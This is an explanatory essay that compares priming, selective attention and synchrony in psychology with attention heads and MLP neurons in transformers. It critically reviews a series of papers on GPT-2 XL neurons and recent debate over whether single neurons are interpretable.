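# Priming and attention as analogies for how neural networks select features

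## What priming, attention and synchrony mean in psychology, and how a transformer layer works

In cognitive psychology, priming occurs when an earlier stimulus changes a person's response to a later, related one. Selective attention means favoring some information over the rest, as when a guest at a party follows one conversation and ignores the others. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have borrowed both terms. Self-attention is a central operation in the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, and several research groups describe the effect of earlier words on a model's later predictions as priming. One line of work adds "phasing", which recalls synchrony, the firing of nerve cells in time with one another.

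Using words like "priming" and "attention" for both neural networks and people suggests that the two pick out relevant information in similar ways. Whether they do depends on what each word means in each field, and psychologists disagree about parts of their own definitions.

### Priming

The classic experiments on priming use the lexical decision task, in which a person sees a string of letters and reports as fast as possible whether it is a word. In *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) showed twelve high school students two strings at once, one above the other. The students pressed "yes" if both were words and "no" otherwise. Some pairs were close associates, such as BREAD and BUTTER or NURSE and DOCTOR. The experimenters made the unassociated pairs by shuffling the same words, for example putting BREAD above DOCTOR, so differences in word length or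 familiarity cannot explain the results. The students took 855 milliseconds on average to respond "yes" to associated pairs and 940 to unassociated ones. Eleven of the twelve were more than 30 milliseconds faster on the associated pairs. The students made no more errors on those pairs, so they were not faster simply because they were less careful.

In textbook priming the prime comes before the target, but these students saw both words at once. Meyer and Schvaneveldt argued that they still worked from top to bottom. When a pair contained one nonword, the students rejected the pair 183 milliseconds sooner if the nonword was on top, as one would expect if they stopped there. If so, the top word served as the prime for the bottom one. Later experimenters showed the two words one after the other, and the usual example now follows that order. Lindsay (2020), for instance, notes in *Attention in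 Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* that people may recognize "doctor" more quickly after "hospital" than after "school".

The best-known explanation is spreading activation, which assumes that memory is a network of concepts joined by associative links. Recognizing one concept activates it, and some of the activation travels along the links to its neighbors. Because a neighbor is then already partly active, the reader needs less evidence from the page to recognize it. Koriat (1981) describes the common form of the assumption, in which activation spreads automatically and gradually weakens with distance from the original concept.

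Meyer and Schvaneveldt mentioned this idea without committing to it. They also compared memory to magnetic tape, suggesting that it might read out only one location at a time and take longer to move to a distant location than to a near one. Their data did not decide between the two explanations, though they thought the tape model could better explain one finding from a second experiment. A later alternative, the compound-cue model, involves no spreading or movement. In this model, as Brodeur et al. (1994) explain in *Investigating the effects of multiple primes*, a person making a lexical decision judges how familiar the prime and target are together, and a related pair feels more familiar. This explanation suits a yes-or-no task but does not describe what happens when people only have to name the target.

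"Priming" refers to a measured effect, which at least three quite different computations could produce. A language model that assigns a higher probability to "doctor" after "hospital" shows something like this effect. Evidence from inside the model would be needed to show that anything resembling spreading activation causes it.

Priming can also slow people down. Lindsay describes negative priming, which involves both priming and selective attention. People respond more slowly to a target that they had to ignore on the previous trial, possibly because their suppression of it has not yet worn off.

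### Selective attention

Modern research on attention began with studies of hearing. In the dichotic listening task, which Colin Cherry introduced in 1953, a listener hears a different stream of speech in each ear and repeats one aloud, a procedure called shadowing. According to the entry on attention in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people could repeat the stream they followed but could report little about the other beyond basic features such as its pitch.

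In *Perception and Communication* (1958), Broadbent explained such results with an idea from telephone engineering. A communication channel can carry only so much information in a given time. For example, one buzzer cannot send a dot and a dash of Morse code at once. Broadbent proposed that the nervous system acts to some extent as a single channel. A filter in front of it admits signals that share some physical feature, such as pitch, loudness or direction. Other signals can wait in a temporary store, but only for seconds.

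At least part of the difficulty of listening to one of two simultaneous voices arises beyond the ear. Broadbent played listeners two questions at the same time, in two voices, and had them answer only one. They did better when they learned which voice mattered before the questions than when they learned it afterward. The timing of the instruction did not change the sounds reaching the ear, so the voices drowning each other out there cannot explain the difference.

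People sometimes take in words from a source they are trying to ignore, so the filter cannot block everything from that source. In *Contextual cues in selective listening*, Treisman (1960) had people shadow, or repeat aloud, the passage in one ear, then switched the two passages between the ears partway through. People occasionally followed the passage to the other ear for a word or two before returning to the correct one. They did so more often when each word of the passage made the next more predictable. Treisman suggested that the filter might raise the threshold for signals from the rejected source, so that a strongly expected word could still get through. Psychologists call this account attenuation because the filter weakens the unattended source instead of blocking it. Other psychologists, partly because people sometimes notice their own name in the ear they are ignoring, placed the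 filter much later, after the listener has worked out what both streams mean.

The standard tool for studying visual attention is the cueing task that Michael Posner developed in the 1970s. A person looks at the center of a screen and presses a key as soon as a target appears to the left or right. Shortly before, an arrow points to the side where the target will probably appear. *Attention and the Detection of Signals* (Posner, Snyder and Davidson, 1980) reports an experiment in which the target was a letter and the arrow was correct on 80 percent of trials. Twelve volunteers responded in 249 milliseconds on average when the letter appeared on the expected side and in 297 when it appeared on the other. After a plus sign, which gave no hint, they took 266 milliseconds, so a correct arrow sped up responses by 17 milliseconds and a wrong one slowed them by 31.

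Posner and colleagues presented evidence that the effect was more specific than good preparation. On some trials, a cue telling volunteers which letter to expect made almost no difference to their response times (267 milliseconds for the expected letter, 270 for an unexpected one and 274 without such a cue). In two other experiments, where people had to choose between responses, they answered faster when the target appeared at the expected place and made no more errors, which counts against the idea that they were merely readier to press the key. People were also poor at preparing for two separate places. When a second location was fairly likely to contain the target, knowing this clearly helped them only if it lay next to the most likely location. The results fit the familiar description of attention as a single spotlight beam.

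Attention can shift while the eyes stay still, but researchers still dispute how independent it is of eye movements. In *Orienting of attention*, Posner (2014) concedes that he was wrong to think early results refuted theories that tie attention to the preparation of eye movements. Brain imaging studies later showed that attention shifts and eye movements activate nearly the same areas, though some single-cell recordings suggested that they involve separate populations of cells.

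The arrow in Posner's task shifts attention before the target appears. Psychologists call this top-down attention because it comes from a person's goals and expectations. They call attention bottom-up when a stimulus draws it through its own properties, as a loud bang or a sudden flash does.

Theories of attention differ on why people need to select at all. Lindsay defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources, which continues Broadbent's line of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts theories of this kind with others that don't assume limited capacity and instead explain selection by the need to act coherently. The Open Encyclopedia's entry on attention illustrates the second view with an old fable about a donkey midway between two identical bales of hay. The donkey sees both bales well but can walk toward only one, and it will starve unless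 something leads it to choose one.

### Synchrony

Nerve cells communicate in brief pulses called spikes. Researchers usually describe a cell's activity by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second, but two cells with the same rate can fire at different times. Synchrony is when cells fire at the same time. If many cells do this, their spikes reach a shared target at nearly the same moment and add up, so they have more influence than scattered spikes would. Signals that arrive together can therefore be processed together, and some theories propose that the brain uses shared timing to mark which features belong to one object.

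Lindsay reviews evidence linking synchrony to attention. When an animal attends to a stimulus, cells within a visual area fire more coherently at frequencies between 30 and 70 cycles per second (roughly 14 to 33 milliseconds per cycle). Cells representing the attended stimulus in two different visual areas also become more synchronized with each other, which may mean that the areas are exchanging more information. Attention also raises firing rates, typically by 20 to 30 percent, so a claim about synchrony needs evidence about timing beyond that increase.

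### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer language model receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through alternating attention layers and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into its prediction.

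Only the attention layers carry information from one token to another. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much token A should receive from token B, the head takes the dot product of A's query and B's key, meaning that it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In models of the GPT type, a token can receive information only from itself and the tokens before it. Written for all tokens at once, the operation is

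$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of one key. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, compare the queries to questions and the keys to places where the answers might be found. That is a useful picture as long as one remembers that both are just lists of numbers.

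Softmax turns scores into shares. Suppose a token can receive information from three tokens, and their scores after division by $\sqrt{d}$ are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, here 11.11.

| Score | $e$ to the power of the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

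The head then uses these attention weights to average the values. If the three value vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the average would be (0.76, 0.33). A fourth learned matrix converts the average into a vector of the same length as the residual stream, and the head adds this vector to the stream. The queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the values and the fourth matrix determine what information is added. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts of a head's work are separable.

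Softmax weights always add up to 1, so tokens compete for them. If a fourth token with a score of 2 joined the three above, the first token's weight would drop from 0.67 to 0.40, although its score had not changed. No visible token gets a weight of zero, so softmax is closer in form to Treisman's attenuation than to a filter that shuts a source out. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. With keys of length 64 the divisor is 8, so the undivided scores in the three-token example would have been 16, 8 and 0, and the first token would have taken more than 99.9 percent of the weight. Zhao and colleagues note that the scaling makes a model more stable and easier to train.

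Each attention head in a layer also weights tokens separately, so the layer has no single spotlight of attention. One head may give a token nearly all its weight while another gives the same token almost none, and the layer adds both heads' outputs to the residual stream.

An MLP layer works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, and each neuron computes

$$a = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

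Here the $x_i$ are the neuron's inputs, the $w_i$ are its connection weights, $b$ is a constant called the bias, and $f$ is the activation function. A common choice for $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Take a neuron with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the activation is 1. If the first input falls to 0, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0.

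The neuron's output goes back into the residual stream through another set of connection weights, and neurons in later layers receive it from there. Neurons in different MLP layers are therefore not directly connected. Elhage and colleagues show that one can still calculate a "virtual" weight for the path between two layers by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights.

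The word "weight" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. Connection weights, such as the entries of the matrices in an attention head, are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Attention weights exist only while the model is processing a particular text. The same head, with the same matrices, will compute different attention weights for "bank" in a sentence about a river bank and in one about a bank loan, because the surrounding tokens supply different keys. A transformer learns the matrices during training but computes the attention weights afresh for every input, so Zhao and colleagues are imprecise when they write at one point that it learns its attention weights during training. Spreading activation similarly involves both lasting links and momentary activity, so anyone comparing transformers with human memory has to specify which kind of weight they mean.

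### How "attention" came into machine learning

The term "attention" is older than the transformer. Around 2014 the usual translation program was a pair of recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The first network compressed the source sentence, whatever its length, into one vector of fixed length, and the second produced the translation from that vector. As Lindsay recounts, a program that Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced in 2014 instead kept a separate vector for each source word. Before each word of the translation, a small additional network used the second network's current state to compute a set of weights, and the program took a weighted average of the source vectors. It could therefore draw on different parts of the source sentence for different words of the translation, which helps when the two languages order their words differently.

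The psychological term "attention" partly fits this design. The weights depended on what was relevant to the program's next word, somewhat as top-down attention depends on a person's task, and they determined what information passed through a bottleneck.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) then introduced the transformer, which removed the recurrence. In self-attention, the tokens of a text supply the queries for one another, and the network can process them in parallel. Lindsay argues that this moved the operation further from attention in the brain. Self-attention has no obvious top-down part and is mainly used to encode each word well in its context. Lindsay suggests that its closest counterpart in psychology may be priming, since priming also changes how people encode a stimulus in light of what came before. The suggestion fits GPT-type models particularly well, because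 in these models later tokens can't affect earlier ones.

Raphaël Millière calls "attention" a potentially misleading label in his entry on transformers (2025) in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The visual cortex of mammals inspired convolutional networks, an earlier design for processing images, but insights from cognitive science did not directly inspire the transformer. Lindsay writes that psychology did inspire machine-learning attention in spirit. The shared name alone is not evidence that the two kinds of attention work alike.

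### Three questions for each comparison

Someone who says that a network shows priming, attention or synchrony could mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the network shows the behavioral effect that psychologists measure. To test this for priming, an experimenter can give a model related and unrelated word pairs much like those used in 1971. Reaction time is of little use here, since a standard transformer runs every token through the same layers, easy or hard. Researchers therefore need a substitute, most often the probability that the model gives to the target word, and they have to assume that this substitute corresponds to human speed.

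A stronger claim is that a similar computation produces the effect. Matching behavior is not enough to establish this. For example, people's reaction times alone have not settled whether priming occurs because activation spreads, a reading point moves or a pair feels familiar. Networks are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can inspect every number in them, change one part and see whether the effect disappears.

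On Broadbent's account, people select what to attend to because they cannot process everything. Zhao and colleagues point out that a transformer with enough computing power processes all parts of its input in parallel, so its attention extracts relations between words and does not make up for a limit on processing. The formula makes the attention weights add up to 1, which is not a sign of scarcity. Still, transformers do have bottlenecks. Elhage and colleagues observe that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and they see hints that some heads and neurons clear out old information to make room. If limited capacity shapes what a transformer selects, the pressure may come from the width of the residual stream, which is a very different limit from the one faced by a person listening to two voices at once.

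## Priming, attention and phasing in the neurons of GPT-2 XL

The smallest part of a language model that researchers have described in these psychological terms is the single neuron. Michael Pichat and colleagues, many of them based in Paris, have written a series of papers on the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?*, propose that three cognitive factors help determine how strongly a neuron responds to a token. They find all three in the sum that a neuron computes before it applies its activation function:

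$$\sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

They identify priming with the inputs $x_i$. If a token strongly activates neurons in one layer, some of that activation passes to neurons in the next, much as activation spreads between concepts in the best-known account of word priming. They identify attention with the connection weights $w_i$. A large weight makes an input count heavily, a weight near zero filters it out, and a negative weight makes it inhibit the neuron. They identify the summation with categorical phasing, their name for a neuron's higher activation when several of its input neurons respond to the same token. The formula doesn't involve timing, although the word "phasing" suggests synchrony between nerve cells.

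The researchers treat each neuron as a category of tokens. The more a token activates the neuron, the more fully it belongs to the category. On this view, the three factors explain how a network sorts tokens into categories and how the categories of one layer give rise to those of the next.

### One sum with three names

A neuron with three inputs, whose weights are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4, shows where each factor appears. The example leaves out the bias and the activation function for now.

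| Token | Input 1 (weight 0.8) | Input 2 (weight 0.5) | Input 3 (weight −0.4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.1 |

Priming is visible in token B. If B activated the first input at 2 instead of 3, its sum would drop from 2.4 to 1.6. Attention explains most of the difference between B and C. An activation of 3 adds 2.4 through the first input but only 1.5 through the second, and the negative weight on the third input lowers C's sum by another 0.4. Phasing is visible in token A, which activates no input above 2 but still has a higher sum than B because two inputs respond to it.

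These factors are hard to separate because all three terms describe one dot product. Raising an input by 1 changes the sum by that input's weight, and raising a weight by 1 changes the sum by its input, so the effect of "priming" depends on "attention" and vice versa. Phasing depends on both. If the second weight were 0.3 instead of 0.5, token A would score 2.2 and fall behind B, although A would still activate two inputs and B only one. Similarly, a final grade computed from weighted exam marks rises with each mark, rises faster for marks in the important exams, and is higher for a student who does well in several of them.

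The summation also gives no bonus for joint activation. Token A's two inputs contribute 1.6 and 1.0, which add up to exactly 2.6. A bonus can arise afterward, from the bias and the activation function. Suppose the bias is −2 and the activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. Either input alone would then produce no activation, while both together would produce 0.6. (GPT-2 XL uses a smoother function with a similar effect.) If artificial neurons have something like a sensitivity to coincidence, it comes more from this threshold than from the addition that the researchers call phasing.

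### The measured correlations

According to *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), an earlier paper in the series, Pichat and colleagues chose GPT-2 XL partly because OpenAI had published connection weights and activation values for the model's neurons in 2023. The model also seemed complex enough to be interesting but easier to study than GPT-4.

The analysis covers the first two MLP layers, numbered 0 and 1, with 6,400 neurons each. For every neuron in layer 1, the researchers took the 10 neurons in layer 0 with the highest connection weights to it. They also took the layer 1 neuron's 100 core tokens, which are the tokens that activate it most strongly on average. These make up the top 0.2 percent of GPT-2 XL's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

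The researchers then checked whether core tokens with higher layer 1 activations also scored higher on a measure of each factor. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Factor | Measure for each core token | Correlation with activation |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | Its activations in the 10 input neurons, added up | 0.94 |
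| Attention | The connection weights of those input neurons that also have it as a core token, added up | 0.999 |
| Phasing, all neurons pooled | The number of input neurons that also have it as a core token | 0.989 |
| Phasing, averaged over neurons | The same number, with a separate correlation for each neuron | 0.976 |

When they calculated the phasing correlation for each neuron separately, it was positive in more than 99 percent of cases.

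Pichat and colleagues report two more correlations in support of the attention factor. Input neurons with stronger connections share more core tokens with the layer 1 neuron (0.989), and the activations of those shared tokens in layer 1 cover a wider range (0.988). They connect the wider range to the psychologist Robert Nosofsky's 1986 model of human categorization. In that model, paying attention to a dimension such as size stretches it, which makes objects of different sizes easier to tell apart. They suggest that a neuron likewise discriminates more finely among tokens that reach it through a strong connection.

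Finally, the researchers put all three factors into one regression, which estimates how much each contributes when the others stay the same. The standardized coefficients were 0.86 for phasing, 0.65 for priming and 0.56 for attention. They advise treating these results as illustrative only, because the data violate the assumptions of the method and the three factors are probably highly correlated.

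### Why the correlations are so high

Much of the agreement follows from the formula, so correlations above 0.9 are less surprising here than they would be in most psychological experiments. If an input has a positive weight, a token that activates it more will raise the sum. The researchers picked the ten inputs with the highest weights, so tokens that activate those inputs should tend to activate the layer 1 neuron too. They note that the results are consistent with the mathematics of the sum. The paper doesn't report how high the correlations are after shuffling the weights, for ten input neurons picked at random, or in an untrained network with random weights, which computes the same kind of sum. Such baselines would help show whether the correlations tell us anything further about GPT-2 XL.

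The way the researchers averaged their data probably raised the figures further. For priming and attention, they seem to have averaged over all 6,400 neurons at each activation rank from 1 to 100, then correlated those averages. If the correlation within each neuron were only 0.1, and the remaining variation were independent between neurons, averaging would shrink that variation so much that the averages would correlate at about 0.99. The researchers' plots of individual example neurons do show a weaker trend than the pooled data.

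The 0.988 for the range of activations also seems to come from comparing very few averages. Spearman's formula gives this value for ten items when two rankings differ only by swapping one neighboring pair. The researchers probably compared ten averages, one for each rank of connection strength.

The 0.976 for phasing is an average of separate correlations, so pooling across neurons can't explain it. Each of the 100 core tokens can have only 0 to 10 input neurons in common with the layer 1 neuron, so many tokens must tie. Even if the count divided them perfectly into five groups of 20, the ties would limit the correlation to 0.98. Ten inputs out of 6,400 seem unlikely to sort the tokens that well. More likely, the researchers averaged the tokens with the same count before calculating each correlation.

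The measures of the three factors also overlap. The attention measure adds up weights only over input neurons that have the token among their core tokens. If all ten weights were 0.5, a token shared with four input neurons would score 2.0 and a token shared with one would score 0.5, which is half the phasing count in each case. The priming measure adds up activations across the same ten neurons, so a token that strongly activates many of them will tend to score high on priming as well. The data are therefore weak evidence for three separate influences.

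The finding about finer discrimination has a similar problem. Strongly connected input neurons share more tokens with the layer 1 neuron, and a larger set of numbers usually spans a wider range. For example, two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, while ten span 0.82 on average. The wider range could therefore come entirely from the larger number of tokens. A fair test would compare sets of the same size.

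The analysis hardly covers filtering and inhibition, which the researchers count as part of attention. An input like the third one in the example, whose weight is −0.4, would not be among the ten highest. The analysis also leaves out the tokens a neuron ignores, since it includes only those that activate the neuron most.

### What the connection measure leaves out

Because neurons in layer 0 reach those in layer 1 only through the residual stream, the connection weight in the OpenAI data is a calculated quantity, a version of the "virtual" weight that Elhage and colleagues describe. For neuron $i$ in layer 0 and neuron $j$ in layer 1 it is

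$$w_{ij}=\sum_k o_{ik}\,g_k\,u_{kj}$$

where $o_{ik}$ is how much neuron $i$ adds to entry $k$ of the residual stream per unit of activation, $g_k$ is a learned scaling factor, and $u_{kj}$ is the weight of that entry in neuron $j$'s input. The sum runs over all 1,600 entries.

This captures only the direct path from one MLP layer to the next. An attention block with 25 heads sits between them and can also pass on what the layer 0 neurons have added, including what they added for earlier tokens. The residual stream also still contains the token's embedding, the vector the model first uses to represent it. A neuron in layer 0 and a neuron in layer 1 may both respond to "lawsuit" because they pick up the same part of its embedding, even if the first has little influence on the second. The correlations would look much the same if the first neuron strongly influenced the second.

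Researchers could tell these possibilities apart with an ablation, by setting the ten input neurons to zero, running the model again and measuring how much the activation of the layer 1 neuron falls. The three later papers in the series on category formation repeatedly call priming, attention and phasing "causal" factors. The terms in a sum are causal in the trivial sense that changing any of them changes the total, but that doesn't establish that these particular ten neurons are why a token activates a particular neuron in layer 1.

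### Are the terms useful as analogies?

Pichat and colleagues describe their borrowed concepts as "heuristic or analogical bridges" between human and artificial intelligence, and do not claim that neurons have a human psychology. They warn against anthropomorphizing algorithms, present the study as exploratory and offer research on brain synchrony as only a partial analogy for phasing. These caveats answer the charge that they have confused a network with a mind. They are also a fair defense of the vocabulary if the analogies help people notice things they would not have noticed from the formula alone.

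The analogies are weak evidence of a deeper similarity. Priming in psychology requires two stimuli, such as "bread" followed by "butter". This study uses one token, and an earlier layer of the network takes the place of the first stimulus. The experiment therefore doesn't test the behavioral effect that gave priming its name. Activation does pass along weighted links, as in theories of spreading activation, but this happens in any neural network.

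The comparison with attention has a different weakness. People can shift their attention within a fraction of a second when an arrow points to where they should look, whereas connection weights are the same for every token. This makes the weights more like the lasting links between concepts in memory than like attention. Nosofsky's model is a better precedent because it represents attention as weights on dimensions, but those weights can change with the categories a person is trying to tell apart.

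The reason for selection also doesn't carry over from human attention to MLP neurons. The researchers attribute human attention to the limited capacity of the nervous system. A neuron's sum has no such limit, because its connection weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, so raising one leaves the others unchanged. The softmax in an attention head is closer to a limited resource than anything in an MLP neuron, because a larger share for one token means less for the rest.

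### Clipping, restructuring and neuron 121

The vocabulary is more useful for describing how particular neurons relate to one another. The researchers distinguish two ways that input neurons can contribute to a neuron's core tokens. In complementation, which they link to attention, different inputs supply different tokens. One might supply "manager" and another the names of the football managers Wenger, Klopp and Mourinho. In intersection, which they link to phasing, several inputs supply the same tokens. For example, one input neuron might respond to weapons and another to kitchen utensils, and both would supply "knife", "mortar" and "cleaver".

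In *The Process of Categorical Clipping*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) call the way a neuron takes over some of an input neuron's tokens and leaves the rest "categorical clipping". The image comes from photo editing, where an editor cuts a figure out of its background. The clipped tokens are those that are core tokens of both neurons. The researchers report that these tokens are relatively few and are more alike than the input neuron's core tokens as a whole. This is plausible, because tokens that have to meet two conditions will often be more alike than tokens that have to meet one.

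Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues call the result "categorical restructuring", in which a layer combines clipped groups into new categories. The main example in *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* (2025) is neuron 121 in layer 1, which they label "unverified assertions". One of its strongest inputs is neuron 3721 in layer 0, labeled "legal concepts". The core tokens of neuron 3721 include "patent", "liability", "lawsuit" and "defendant", but none of these four appears in the examples of tokens it shares with neuron 121, which include "charges", "claims", "accusations" and "allegations". Neurons 6356 and 5207, with the much vaguer labels "document elements" and "linguistic elements", also contribute tokens about doubtful claims. Neuron 121 shares "claim" and "allegedly" with all three input neurons, and "purported", "reportedly", "alleges" and "alleged" with two.

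This example is appealing because a person looking only at the three input neurons might not guess that they have the language of allegation in common. It is also easy to explain in ordinary terms. The neuron responds most to tokens that several of its inputs respond to, and those tokens happen to have a clear theme.

The tokens of other neurons share a less clear theme. Neuron 1 in layer 1 receives "Juan" and "Nicarag" from one input, "transfer" and "stint" from another, and "goalkeeper" and "relegation" from a third. The label "cultural & social contexts" covers all of these, but it would also cover many other words. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, sorted the tokens into groups, and a language model asked to find a theme will usually find one. Pichat and colleagues caution that the groups are a product of this method and not intrinsic to the neurons.

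The same paper also reports statistics on thousands of neurons, but they rely on weak comparisons. The researchers measure how similar two tokens are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Groups of tokens that a neuron shares with different inputs had an average similarity of 0.45, which they interpret as partial convergence in meaning. They compare this figure with 0.5, which is arbitrary here, instead of making the obvious comparison with randomly chosen groups of tokens.

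They also report that the tokens in a clipped group rarely have similar activation values. In 88 percent of cases, the average difference in activation between the group's tokens was larger than the 25th percentile of the differences among all 100 core tokens. But the average difference within a random group would usually be larger than that too.

The last reported result is that categories change in meaning from layer to layer. In 99.8 percent of 138,367 comparisons, the tokens in a layer 0 group were more similar to one another than to the tokens in a layer 1 group. But GPT-4o had grouped the layer 0 tokens because they seemed related, so one would expect this even if the second group came from the same neuron. The categories may well differ between layers, but to show it, the researchers would have to find that groups from different layers are less similar to each other than groups from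 the same layer are.

### Attention inside a single neuron

The series also uses "attention" in another sense. In *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) ask whether a neuron's activation level separates one kind of token from another. For example, if a neuron responded to both legal and sports words, it might respond more strongly to the legal ones. Its strongest activations would then single out one part of its category.

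The first test divided each neuron's 100 core tokens into five groups by meaning and compared the groups' average activations. With groups based on the similarity of embeddings, the averages differed significantly in 21 percent of the neurons that could be analyzed in layer 0 and 31 percent in layer 1. With groups made by a GPT-4 model, the figures were 18 and 30 percent. Chance alone should produce about 5 percent, so meaning and activation are related in some neurons, though not in most.

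Even where the averages differ, the groups overlap almost completely. For each group, the researchers counted how many of the neuron's tokens had activations between those of the group's weakest and strongest tokens. On average, this range contained 4.5 to 5.1 times as many tokens as the group. With five groups of 20 tokens, the ratio would be 5 if every group's range covered all 100 tokens, so the measured ratio is about as high as it can be.

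The researchers then worked in the opposite direction and divided the core tokens by activation into four equal groups. The average similarity within a group rose from 0.35 for the weakest quarter to 0.39 for the strongest in layer 0, and from 0.38 to 0.43 in layer 1. When they instead drew the boundaries at natural gaps in the activation values, the rise was somewhat larger in layer 0 (from 0.39 to 0.47) than in layer 1 (from 0.44 to 0.50).

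The tokens that activate a neuron most strongly are slightly more alike than the rest of its core tokens. Pichat and colleagues call the relationship "tenuous" and find it only at very high activation levels. What a neuron adds to the residual stream is proportional to its activation. It has no separate step that picks out these tokens for special treatment, although calling the relationship attention suggests one.

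### Does one neuron stand for one category?

All of this work assumes that it makes sense to ask what category a neuron represents. Many researchers have doubted this because neurons often respond to things that seem unrelated. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a paper on language models, Anthropic (2023) concluded from the prevalence of polysemantic neurons that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

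The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons and uses each neuron for several features. This works as long as few features are present at once. To recover the features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one token.

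*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a neuron's category as a space whose dimensions are the groups of tokens it has taken over from its input neurons. A token that activates the neuron moderately strongly belongs to only one of these groups, so two such tokens may have little in common. A token that activates it very strongly belongs to several groups, and the tokens in this overlap are more alike. Neuron 121 fits this description, since "claim" and "allegedly" both belong to the same three groups.

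The account explains why a neuron can seem to have one meaning if one looks only at the tokens that activate it most, and several if one includes weaker activations. Superposition can also explain this, since the feature that best matches a neuron's weights will produce its highest activations, and many features that match less well will produce the weaker ones. The two accounts are compatible. Pichat and colleagues describe which inputs make a neuron respond to varied tokens, while superposition is a theory of why training would produce such a neuron.

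Pichat and colleagues also cite Haider and colleagues (2025), who found that different concepts activate a polysemantic neuron within different ranges, with little overlap. This fits poorly with the study of intra-neuronal attention, where the groups overlapped almost entirely. One possible reason is that Haider and colleagues took their concepts from labeled text classification datasets, while Pichat and colleagues subdivided each neuron's top 100 tokens, which may all belong to the same range.

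In 2026, opinion about single neurons began to shift. *NeuronScope* (2026), a January paper on automatic explanations, still treated it as established that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns, and its method describes each pattern separately. In the same month, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. If so, researchers tracing how a model arrives at an answer could get a short list of relevant parts without training a second network.

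Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the boldest case for neurons in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames problems in the model's architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same model size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. For language models, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one function each. He presents all this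 as a working hypothesis.

The companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize. It also allows a neuron to have more than one "mode", such as one that mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for "tornado". To test sparsity, the researchers took the parts of a Qwen model in use for each token, excluding one part that is always on. They kept the most active 7.8 percent of the neurons in those parts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

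A pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons grew about twentyfold, so explaining a prediction of the largest model means examining far more of them. Sparsity also doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning, since a model could use few neurons at a time even if each served several unrelated functions.

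It is also unclear how far descriptions of neurons hold beyond the text researchers used to develop them. testingthewaters (2026) raises this concern about the Goodfire results in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, since much of the point of interpretability is to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations.

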